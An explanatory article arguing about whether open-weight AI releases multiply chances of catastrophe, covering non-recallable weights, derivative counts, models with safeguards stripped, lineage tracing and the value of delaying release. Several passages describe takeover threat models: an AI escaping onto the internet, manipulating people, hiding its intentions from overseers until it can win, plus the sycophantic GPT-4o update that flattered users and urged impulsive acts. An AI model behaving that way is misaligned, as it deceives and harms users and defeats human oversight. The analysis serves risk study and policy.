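# Open-weight AI release and the number of critical attempts

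## Open-weight models and the idea of a critical attempt

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model only through a service. Open release has made AI cheaper to study and easier to adapt, but it has also raised a worry about catastrophe. Anyone can build new systems from published weights, nobody can take the weights back, and if the model is capable enough, each new system may be another chance for something to go irreparably wrong. This worry combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

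### Weights, and what their holder can do

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight. In training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output comes closer. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a very long list of numbers that holds nearly all of the model's ability. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Someone who downloads the finished weights gets the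 result of that work for free.

A customer of a closed service gets much less. She sends a request to the developer's computers and receives an answer, and the developer can screen both for harmful content. The developer can also identify users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. A person who holds the weights can run the model on her own machine with nobody watching. She can leave out any filter the developer packaged with the weights, because the filter is a separate program. She can also train the model further, alter its weights in other ways, and give the result to anybody. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats tampering and uncontrolled spread as the defining difficulties of managing the risks of such models.

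Some closed developers also let customers retrain a hosted copy of a model for a fee, and this too can override safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. But unlike open-weight developers, closed developers can still see what these customers are doing and cut them off.

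Holding the weights also doesn't guarantee being able to use them. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, about $200,000 worth before counting servers. Renting the hardware is often easier. But they noted that a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, runs on a personal computer.

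Most of these releases are not open source, though people often call them that. An open-source model usually comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Most leading published models come without the data or the training code, and Meta's Llama models also carry a restrictive licence. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. At the first, no outsider can use the model. The next three allow access through chat applications, programming interfaces and hosted retraining. The weights become downloadable at the fifth level, and the last two add data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. The fifth level is the one that matters for catastrophic risk. Missing training data makes it harder to reproduce a model or to find out why it behaves as it does, but anyone with the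 weights can still run or change it.

### From a download to an agent

Suppose a veterinary clinic wants help writing its letters but doesn't want its clients' records on somebody else's servers. It downloads an open-weight model. The model's letters are fluent but sound nothing like the clinic, so a technician trains it further on two thousand of the clinic's old replies. Further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning. It changes the weights somewhat and produces a derivative model. The released model that the derivative descends from is its base model. People usually picture derivatives as coming from fine-tuning, but they can also be made by compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware or by merging the weights of two models. The technician puts the new model online, and a clinic in another country downloads it and fine-tunes it again on its own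 letters, without the original developer ever having heard of either clinic.

The first clinic now wants the model, which so far only writes, to book appointments as well. The technician adds a program that passes it the day's emails, lets it read and change the calendar, keeps notes of what it has done, and runs it repeatedly until the task is finished. This kind of program is called a scaffold. The model and the scaffold together make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act as well as answer. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but the system can now send messages in the clinic's name and, if the clinic permits it, order medicines. What an agent can do therefore depends on the base model, the changes people have made to it, the scaffold, and the permissions, and the original developer contributed only the base model.

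The technician and both clinics are downstream actors, a term for anyone other than the original developer who modifies, builds on or runs a released model. Tse and colleagues group downstream actors by their skills and resources. Ordinary users run what others have made; skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it; and a few actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. These groups can also use each other's work. For example, a team can remove a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without having the team's skill.

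### The first critical try

The other half of the worry comes from an older debate about uncontrollable AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In the third entry, he argues that alignment, or getting a powerful AI to act as people intend or at least not kill them, has to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence. If it fails, he writes, everyone dies, "and then we don't get to try again".

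His examples of dangerous systems include one that could design microscopic machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay an unwitting person to combine the ingredients. Another could break into enough computers to build something more intelligent than itself. A third could handle people like machinery through any two-way channel.

Yudkowsky contrasts a critical attempt with ordinary science and engineering, where people build a thing, watch it break and build it better. He grants that with unlimited retries humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound, and that people can learn a good deal beforehand from weaker systems. But he doubts that those lessons carry over. Training has to happen at a level where mistakes are survivable, and conditions change so much between that level and a dangerous one that a fix may stop working. Some problems may hardly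 show up until systems reach the dangerous level. His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks some of this is less peculiar to AI than it sounds. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), he remarks that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, with respect to whether the water is poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People have also got very hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising where errors did little harm. He thinks the core concern is that such practice may not teach enough about the dangerous case. In his account, the first critical try comes when AI acquires a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower humanity if it tried. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage according to whether one AI holds it alone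 or several share it.

Carlsmith observes that even if people get the first critical attempt right, others may follow, for instance when somebody builds a still more powerful AI. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, and then weaker and weaker ones; further down the list he mentions "some eager open-source collaborative" among the candidates. He therefore holds that whoever succeeds first must use that success to stop everyone else, which he considers close to hopeless.

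A critical attempt, whether or not it is the first, is an occasion on which someone operates an AI system able to cause irrecoverable catastrophe, so that failure leaves no second chance. The clinic's booking agent does not qualify, however badly it goes wrong, but the same agent built on a far more capable base model might. This notion is also wider than Yudkowsky's because it does not require the AI to be misaligned. If someone who wants to start a pandemic uses such a system and it obeys perfectly, that is a critical attempt too.

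### Misuse and loss of control

That last case is misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses a model to cause. On a small scale, a fraudster might download the clinic's derivative, which writes like a trusted vet, and have it write false invoices to send to pet owners.

Loss of control is harm from an AI that pursues goals nobody gave it and that people cannot stop. If a clinic tells its agent to keep the calendar full and the agent starts inventing patients, nobody wanted that, but it isn't loss of control because a receptionist can switch the agent off. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that loss of control would require. The system needs capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, such as evading oversight or copying itself to new machines. It needs a propensity to use them in that way. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, with access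 to important systems and permission to act on them. Open release most clearly affects the opportunity, because the downstream actor who downloads the model decides what it may access.

The two kinds of harm can overlap. Someone could instruct an AI to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe it should be free, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the routes to losing control. Such a case begins as misuse but may end with nobody controlling the AI, not even the person who gave the instruction.

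The distinction matters because the argument about open release applies differently to each side of it, and experts disagree about how. Tse and colleagues analyse misuse and accidents in detail but leave loss of control off their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their judgement about the evidence so far does not establish that the two kinds of release are equally safe in this respect, especially as nobody has yet observed a loss-of-control catastrophe under either.

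The blogger Scott Alexander covers both misuse and loss of control in his 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that an open-weight model is by design impossible to align permanently against either, since anybody can retrain it. But he expects misuse to give warning, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero, so he expects the early cases to be small and governments to react fiercely to them. An AI planning a takeover would give no such warning, because it would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He still concludes that open weights are less dangerous for loss of control than for misuse. The best closed models are about six months ahead, and if they are aligned, they can use that lead to prepare defences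 before a dangerous open model arrives.

Both parts of this argument depend on conditions that may not hold. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. The six months help only if the closed models are aligned, and he says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

### The argument in six premises

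Put together, these ideas yield an argument that open release multiplies critical attempts. It has six premises.

1. Nobody can recall a release. Once people have copied the weights, the developer has no means of withdrawing them.
2. Many downstream actors modify the model or build on it.
3. The model's safeguards do not survive modification.
4. Some of the resulting systems are critical attempts.
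5. These attempts can fail separately, so the risk adds up from one to the next.
6. The attempts would not have happened without the release.

The conclusion is that each release of a sufficiently capable open-weight model multiplies the number of critical attempts and so raises the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe.

The number of attempts a release adds depends on how many people build on the model, how many of their systems are dangerous enough to count, and how many of those systems would have existed anyway. Because the model can't be recalled, that number doesn't fall once somebody notices trouble. The loss of safeguards makes each attempt more likely to go wrong. Only premise 5 addresses whether more attempts mean more risk. If a hundred attempts each have a one per cent chance of catastrophe and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about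 63 per cent. The chance stays at one per cent if the attempts all have the same outcome because they either share one decisive flaw or all lack it.

Three of the premises are mainly empirical. Casper and colleagues summarize them when they write that open-weight models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". Researchers can check whether copies persist after a withdrawal, count derivatives, and measure how much effort someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard, which they call tamper resistance. The word "survive" in the claim about safeguards needs some care. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the remaining questions are how much effort that takes and who has the resources to do it.

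Premise 4 depends much more on definitions. Open-weight models differ enormously. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that some of the ten most downloaded text models on the hosting site Hugging Face are about 400 times the size of others. Applying the premise therefore requires deciding how capable a system must be before running it counts as critical, and also what counts as one attempt. If a thousand people run identical copies of one agent, that could be a thousand attempts or a single attempt in a thousand places, and the argument gives very different totals depending on which definition is used. The choice of unit also affects premise 5, but once it is settled, whether derivatives of one base model fail together is a question of fact.

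Premise 6 depends on what one compares the release with. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as how much a release raises risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. This leaves open whether to compare the release with the open models already in circulation, with closed services that a determined person could trick, or with the similar model that a rival developer would have published a month later. Once that is settled, the rest is an empirical question, but a hard one to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release.

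## Why a released model cannot be recalled

For the purposes of premise 1, recalling a model means ending the use of the copies people already have. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* similarly defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act uses "withdrawal" for measures that aim to keep a system from reaching the market. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model do either. Because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, a developer could arguably recall an open-weight model in the legal sense by asking everyone to delete their copies, but this would be a recall under premise 1 only if people actually stopped using them.

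### What a developer can still do

A developer that regrets a release can get the model delisted, meaning the hosting site takes the weights down. This stops new downloads from that site, but anyone who has already saved the weights can still pass them on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that users can also spread weights over peer-to-peer networks against the developer's wishes.

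The developer can also try to revoke the licence. If that works, a law-abiding company has a reason to stop using the model, but the weights run just as well without a licence. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, a common choice for open-weight models, grant their main rights perpetually and irrevocably. Restrictions on use are hard to enforce even while a licence is valid. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it. Some developers set conditions for downloading the weights. Anyone who wants the weights of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model family, from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the site records their agreement. The record may help to trace who took a copy, but it gives the developers no control over what happens to the copy.

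A developer can effectively recall a closed model by shutting down its hosted service, as long as nobody outside has the weights. If the model is open-weight, shutting down the service cuts off only the customers who never downloaded the weights, and they can often move to another company that hosts them. The developer's other option is to publish a corrected version, which doesn't change the copies already released.

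### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to one model and released another model that it could not take back. On Thursday 24 April it began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, finishing the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or agree to the change.

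In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The files take up about 61 and 13 gibibytes, so either model fits on an ordinary memory stick. Casper and colleagues report that the larger model is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. One user can download a model many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users or surviving copies, but OpenAI would have no way to trace all those files.

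Casper and colleagues are comparing what OpenAI could do in each case, and they don't claim that gpt-oss had a fault like GPT-4o's. The reversal ended the use of the flattering version but could not undo what people had done on its advice since Thursday. Being able to recall a model helps when people notice a problem while they can still act. If the first sign of trouble in a critical attempt is the catastrophe, a closed developer that needs four days to notice and react is not much better off than an open one.

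Being unable to recall a model also has benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire models, after which researchers can no longer reproduce results that depended on those models. A clinic that has saved its own copy of the model it uses to write letters won't have it unexpectedly replaced by one that writes differently.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an existing open-weight model, on posts from a message board notorious for racism and antisemitism, then used bots running the new model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where other researchers soon objected.

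According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, Hugging Face first removed only the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser. People could still download the model. The company also rushed out a feature to restrict who could have the weights, and then disabled access completely. By then, The Gradient (2022) reported, people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times. Several had made it available elsewhere and posted the links on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News.

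The takedown had some effect, because people who were merely curious now had to look for a copy, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it. Even without the copies, a person with some skill could have recreated it, because GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public. The case concerns offensive text, though, so it gives little idea of how hard governments would hunt for copies of a model that could help start a pandemic.

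Announcing a removal in advance can increase the number of copies. When the model-sharing site Civitai said in May 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people, its users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat channel with hundreds of members who found the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. A developer that wants to delist a model quietly therefore has a reason not to warn anyone, including honest users who would want time to switch.

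### Why fixes reach only those who install them

OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone by changing the model on its own computers, since every conversation already passed through them. Downloaded weights are files that do not update automatically. Somebody has to learn that a corrected version exists, download it and replace the old one. Tse and colleagues write that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, which is not guaranteed.

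For many downstream actors, this takes more than a download. Suppose the developer of the clinic's base model finds that it sometimes misstates drug doses and publishes new weights. The technician can't simply swap them in, because the clinic runs a derivative. He or she has to repeat the fine-tuning on the two thousand letters, check that the results still sound right, and make sure the booking agent still works. The second clinic, which built on the first clinic's derivative, has to wait for the first to do all this or start again from the new base model. It may also never hear about the fault. Each further derivative adds another person who has to notice the fix and make the effort to apply it.

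Whether people install a fix also depends on what they want from the model. The clinic's staff don't want wrong doses, so they will probably install a fix if they hear about it and can afford the work. Someone who downloaded a model because it would help with a weapon has a strong reason to keep the old version. Fixes can therefore prevent many accidents but very little misuse. Their effect on loss of control depends on who is running the system. Most people don't want an agent to escape their control, but the developer first has to discover the flaw, and the few people who would like an AI to escape will decline the fix.

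### How far the premise holds

A copy is of little use to someone who can't run it, and the largest models need the kind of hardware that Solaiman and colleagues priced at $200,000 or more. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. If everyone else has to rent hardware, cloud companies could in principle refuse to serve them, which would come close to disabling their copies.

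But the hardware needed for a given ability keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, because OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each instead of the common 16. That chip costs about $25,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues used. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have.

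Many users rely on a company to run the model for them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish specialised model hosts, which know what models their customers use, from general cloud platforms and from people's own machines. A developer could ask the specialised hosts to drop a model or install a fix, and a few agreements might cover many customers. This would not affect people who run the model on their own computers, including anyone who deliberately avoided depending on a host.

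Old models also fall out of use. *Beyond the Binary* found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced models less than a year old, which suggests that people move on quickly. This makes accidents with old models rarer, but does less to prevent misuse. A model file that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can give the same help in 2036, and it will be less dangerous then only if defences have improved.

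Developers can also lose control of closed weights. Meta at first gave its LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. Kapoor and colleagues cite the case to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Weights stolen from a developer's computers could not be recalled either. But a theft has to succeed first, and the thief may then keep the weights secret, whereas an open release gives them to everyone at once.

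Nobody can guarantee that every copy of a released model is gone, because one saved file is enough to make any number of new ones and no search can prove that it found them all. Developers and hosts can still affect how many people keep using the model and how difficult or expensive it is to use. Premise 1 therefore needs a small correction: the number of attempts can fall after somebody notices trouble, but nobody can force it to zero. How much a reduction helps depends on where the danger comes from. If thousands of careless users might each cause a catastrophe by accident, delisting the model and releasing a fix will remove most of the attempts if the two measures together reach nine in ten of those users. If the danger comes from one well-funded group that has already saved the weights, the same measures won't prevent any of its attempts.

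### What it is worth to wait

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Economists have studied choices of this kind since 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it afterwards. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If a step is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value. Someone who compares only the average benefits and costs of acting today leaves this value out and will take the irreversible step too readily.

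Suppose that releasing a model has a value of 10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. If the developer waits a year, the value of a safe release falls to 9, but the developer learns whether the model is safe. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it closed, for a value of 0.

At a 5 per cent chance of danger, releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 on average, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. Waiting is better, but a developer who checked only whether the value of releasing was positive would release. At a 0.5 per cent chance, releasing now is better, at 9.45 compared with 8.96 for waiting. The two are equal when the chance of danger is 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.

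Waiting is the better choice at 5 per cent only because the release is irreversible. Suppose the developer could offer the same model as a closed service for the same benefit, and shut it down at the first sign of danger after losing 5 instead of 100. Releasing at once would then be worth 9.25, which is more than waiting.

The result also assumes that the year's research shows whether the model is dangerous. In the table below, the research instead finds a real danger only some of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the developer releases the model if the research finds no danger.

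| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait, danger always found | Wait, found half the time | Wait, found one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.50 | 8.55 | 6.05 | 4.05 |
| 1% | 8.90 | 8.91 | 8.41 | 8.01 |
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.96 | 8.71 | 8.51 |

If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the year would expose the danger at least 19 per cent of the time. If it would do so only 10 per cent of the time, waiting is never better than both alternatives. The developer does at least as well by releasing now if the chance of danger is below about 9 per cent, and by not releasing at all if it is higher.

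The size of the loss matters just as much. Waiting is better than releasing now when the chance of danger, times the chance of finding it, times the loss, exceeds the harm from delay times the chance that the model is safe. Suppose the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, which someone worried about human extinction might still think far too low. The break-even chance of danger then falls to about 0.01 per cent if the year's delay would reveal every danger, and 0.1 per cent if it would reveal one in ten. Two people can therefore accept this reasoning and still disagree about a release because one has a much larger catastrophe in mind.

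How much a developer would learn by waiting a year depends on how it uses that year. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. Wider use exposed the problem within days. Keeping a model unused for a year would provide no such evidence. Offering it first as a closed service, a form of staged release, would provide some while the developer can still withdraw the model. But a year of closed service would mainly show what people do with the model without access to its weights, and some of the dangers of an open release appear only when people can change the weights.

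## How many derivative models there are and what they change

Premise 2 holds that many downstream actors modify a released model or build on it. The easiest evidence to cite for this is the size of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By July 2026, it hosted about 2.9 million model repositories (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026).

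A repository is a folder of files with a page describing them. The same model can appear in dozens of repositories, so the figure of 2.9 million is much larger than the number of models that behave differently from one another. It also excludes models and agents that people keep private.

### What each kind of derivative changes

Some repositories contain a model already on the site, either as an exact copy or in a file format for different software. These copies behave like the original.

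A compressed version stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it, as gpt-oss does. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. The copy took up 4.4 gigabytes, while an uncompressed model of that size takes roughly 15. They sampled weights from the same positions in the copy and the original and found a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Compression can make a model somewhat less accurate but otherwise changes it little.

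An adapter is a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the base model. The base's own weights stay the same, but the combination can behave quite differently. If the clinic's technician had trained an adapter, the second clinic could have downloaded a small file and added it to its own copy of the base. Full fine-tuning changes the base's weights directly. Either method can change what a model tends to do, including what it refuses to do, and may also add ability, depending on the training. Training on two thousand letters mostly teaches a model a style, but an actor with far more data and computing power could teach it skills that the base lacked.

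A merge combines the weights of several models, often by taking a weighted average, and can combine its parents' separate skills. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging takes little expertise and sometimes doesn't even require a graphics chip, and that roughly 30 per cent of the models on a Hugging Face leaderboard were merges. But people enter leaderboards to get high scores, so the entries are a poor guide to what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that merges made up only 1.3 per cent of 2025 downloads in a sample of the most downloaded models.

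People can build an agent around a model without changing its weights or uploading anything. The agent can do more than the model alone, but it isn't a derivative model.

### Following a family from its base

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can label it with the name of the model it came from, and the study used these labels to draw family trees.

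One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. The base has 18 children, 13 of them compressed versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the other 128 models descend from those two and inherit the changes made in them. Some of the 128 may behave just like their parents, because later generations also include compressed versions.

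Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. In about 41,000 cases, the parent was itself a fine-tune of something else, and in about 11,000 the grandparent was too. A few lineages are nearly 40 generations long. Many trees are much shallower, with a large number of people modifying the same base and nobody modifying the results.

Information about a model gets lost as others build on it. The page that describes a parent model is on average about twice as long as its child's, and the descriptions of about 30 per cent of derivatives contain phrases that suggest software wrote them. The stated licence changes in 15 per cent of the recorded steps from parent to child, usually towards fewer restrictions, even where this may breach the parent's terms. A person who downloads a distant descendant may not learn what the original developer prohibited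 or what others have changed since. Laufer and colleagues also found that related models resemble one another, but they measured this in labels and descriptions, which is weak evidence that the models behave alike.

### Which bases people build on

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per model per user per day. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. Individual users without a stated affiliation received 33.8 per cent, and international or online groups received 23.8 per cent.

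Three groups that mainly convert and compress other developers' models received over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Crediting those downloads to the three groups makes the ecosystem look less dependent on large companies than it is, because someone who downloads a compressed DeepSeek model from one of them is still using DeepSeek's work.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models. The share based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and later fell to 11 per cent. The data excludes conversions meant for running a model locally and anything with five or fewer downloads, but it still contains some junk. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

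In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It said the Qwen family was growing by 180 to 210 repositories a day. But Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives that same month. The gap may come from different definitions. For example, a company could include models on other sites, or count derivatives of derivatives where someone else counts only direct ones.

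The premise concerns what happens after each release, so the number of derivatives per base model matters more than the total. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models. That averages about 330 derivatives per model by Hugging Face's count and about 650 by Alibaba's. The number probably varies widely between models, because a few popular ones get most of the attention. The averages also include compressed copies, so they don't show that a typical release leads to hundreds of models with new behaviour.

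### From repositories to models in use

Many of the 2.9 million repositories are not derivatives. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that over 60 per cent of models on the site have no recorded parent. Some of these are original models or abandoned experiments, and others are derivatives whose makers didn't fill in the parent label, which is optional and unverified. If that proportion still holds, at most about 1.2 million repositories are declared derivatives.

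Removing the duplicates would reduce the number further, but it is hard to say by how much. In the Granite family, 13 of the base model's 18 direct derivatives are the same model in compressed form. That proportion may not be typical, and it covers only one generation of one family.

The 191,072 recorded fine-tunes are a better starting point for counting models with changed behaviour. They made up about a tenth of the models in the 2025 study. If that proportion held, there would be about 300,000 such repositories in July 2026. This estimate is rough because it leaves out adapters, merges and unlabelled fine-tunes, and includes fine-tunes that barely changed the model.

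Far fewer are widely used. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, which is a low bar, and that these accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the site's August report, says that 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. That would be about 43,500 repositories. If a tenth of those are fine-tunes, about 4,350 fine-tuned models are widely used.

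Most downloads are also of small models. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million weights, according to Longpre and colleagues, while gpt-oss-120b has nearly 300 times as many. Size is an imperfect measure of ability, but a derivative of a model that small is an unlikely candidate for a critical attempt. The argument depends much more on how many people modify the largest and most capable models, which totals for the whole site don't show.

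The figure of 4,500 is more relevant to accidents, since a model nobody runs can't cause one. It is too low for misuse, because someone can make a derivative and misuse it without anyone else running it.

### Models published without safeguards

In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that searching Hugging Face for two common labels returns about 7,000 models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed. This count is easy to check but crude, because it misses models without those labels and counts compressed copies as separate models.

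10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a newer and more detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for a longer list of terms, went through everything that known producers had published, and used a language model to sort the 17,727 candidates, which left 12,360 repositories.

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
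| Compressed re-uploads | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

Two thirds of the total are compressed re-uploads, and about 4,000 are originals or merges. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61 per cent of these producers published only one. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025 and about 338 each month afterwards, when automation had reduced the skill required. The numbers are approximate because no human checked the sorting, and they cover only public repositories on one site.

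An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 language models, or at most 1.7 per cent. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but fewer than 8 per cent had more than 10,000, so a small minority must account for most of the total. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 20 million downloads. It is Mistral AI's own release, so the study evidently also counted models from which nobody had removed safeguards.

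The study's average implies about 179 million downloads altogether. Dividing this by the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues analysed would not give a valid share, because they removed repeated downloads and the 179 million comes from the site's ordinary statistics. The share of downloads that goes to models with deliberately removed safeguards is unknown.

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use or recommend these models. It found 1,643 and classified 411, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This is some evidence that people build on these models as well as collect them, although 37 per cent of the applications are general chatbots and many of the others are probably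 not agents.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

If a model's label is missing or false, its weights may still show which model it came from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its base than to an unrelated model. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model and compares it with samples from 37 well-known bases. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage, comparing each with eight possible bases. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and it produced no false matches in the other 107 pairings. These results are encouraging, but the test was small.

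The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. If *y* stands for the sampled weights of the merge and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for those of its parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, where the proportions *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on add up to 1.

A merged model's parents usually share a base and are nearly identical, so many different proportions would fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base from every term, which leaves the change that each fine-tune made. These changes are usually different enough to tell apart. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates came within 0.011 of the true proportions. The method works only if the investigator already has the likely parents to compare.

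Similarity alone doesn't show which of two related models came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out the order by using a third model from the same family. If two people fine-tune the same parent separately, and their changes are equally large but unrelated, the directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles. From one child, the directions to the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart, because getting to the sibling also involves undoing the first child's changes. To decide which of two models is the parent, Li and colleagues measure the angle at each between the other model and the third, and choose the model with the wider angle. With 176 models from 16 families, they got the order right 95.3 per cent of the time. However, they checked their answers against what people had declared on Hugging Face, so errors in those declarations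 would affect the result.

These methods require access to the weights. When a company offers only a service, an investigator can compare the service's answers with those of known models. Li and colleagues ran an existing test of this kind and found that it detected 91 per cent of related pairs, and 99 per cent of the pairs it flagged were related. An investigator could therefore sometimes establish that an unlabelled chatbot runs on a Qwen derivative, if she knows the chatbot exists and can query it.

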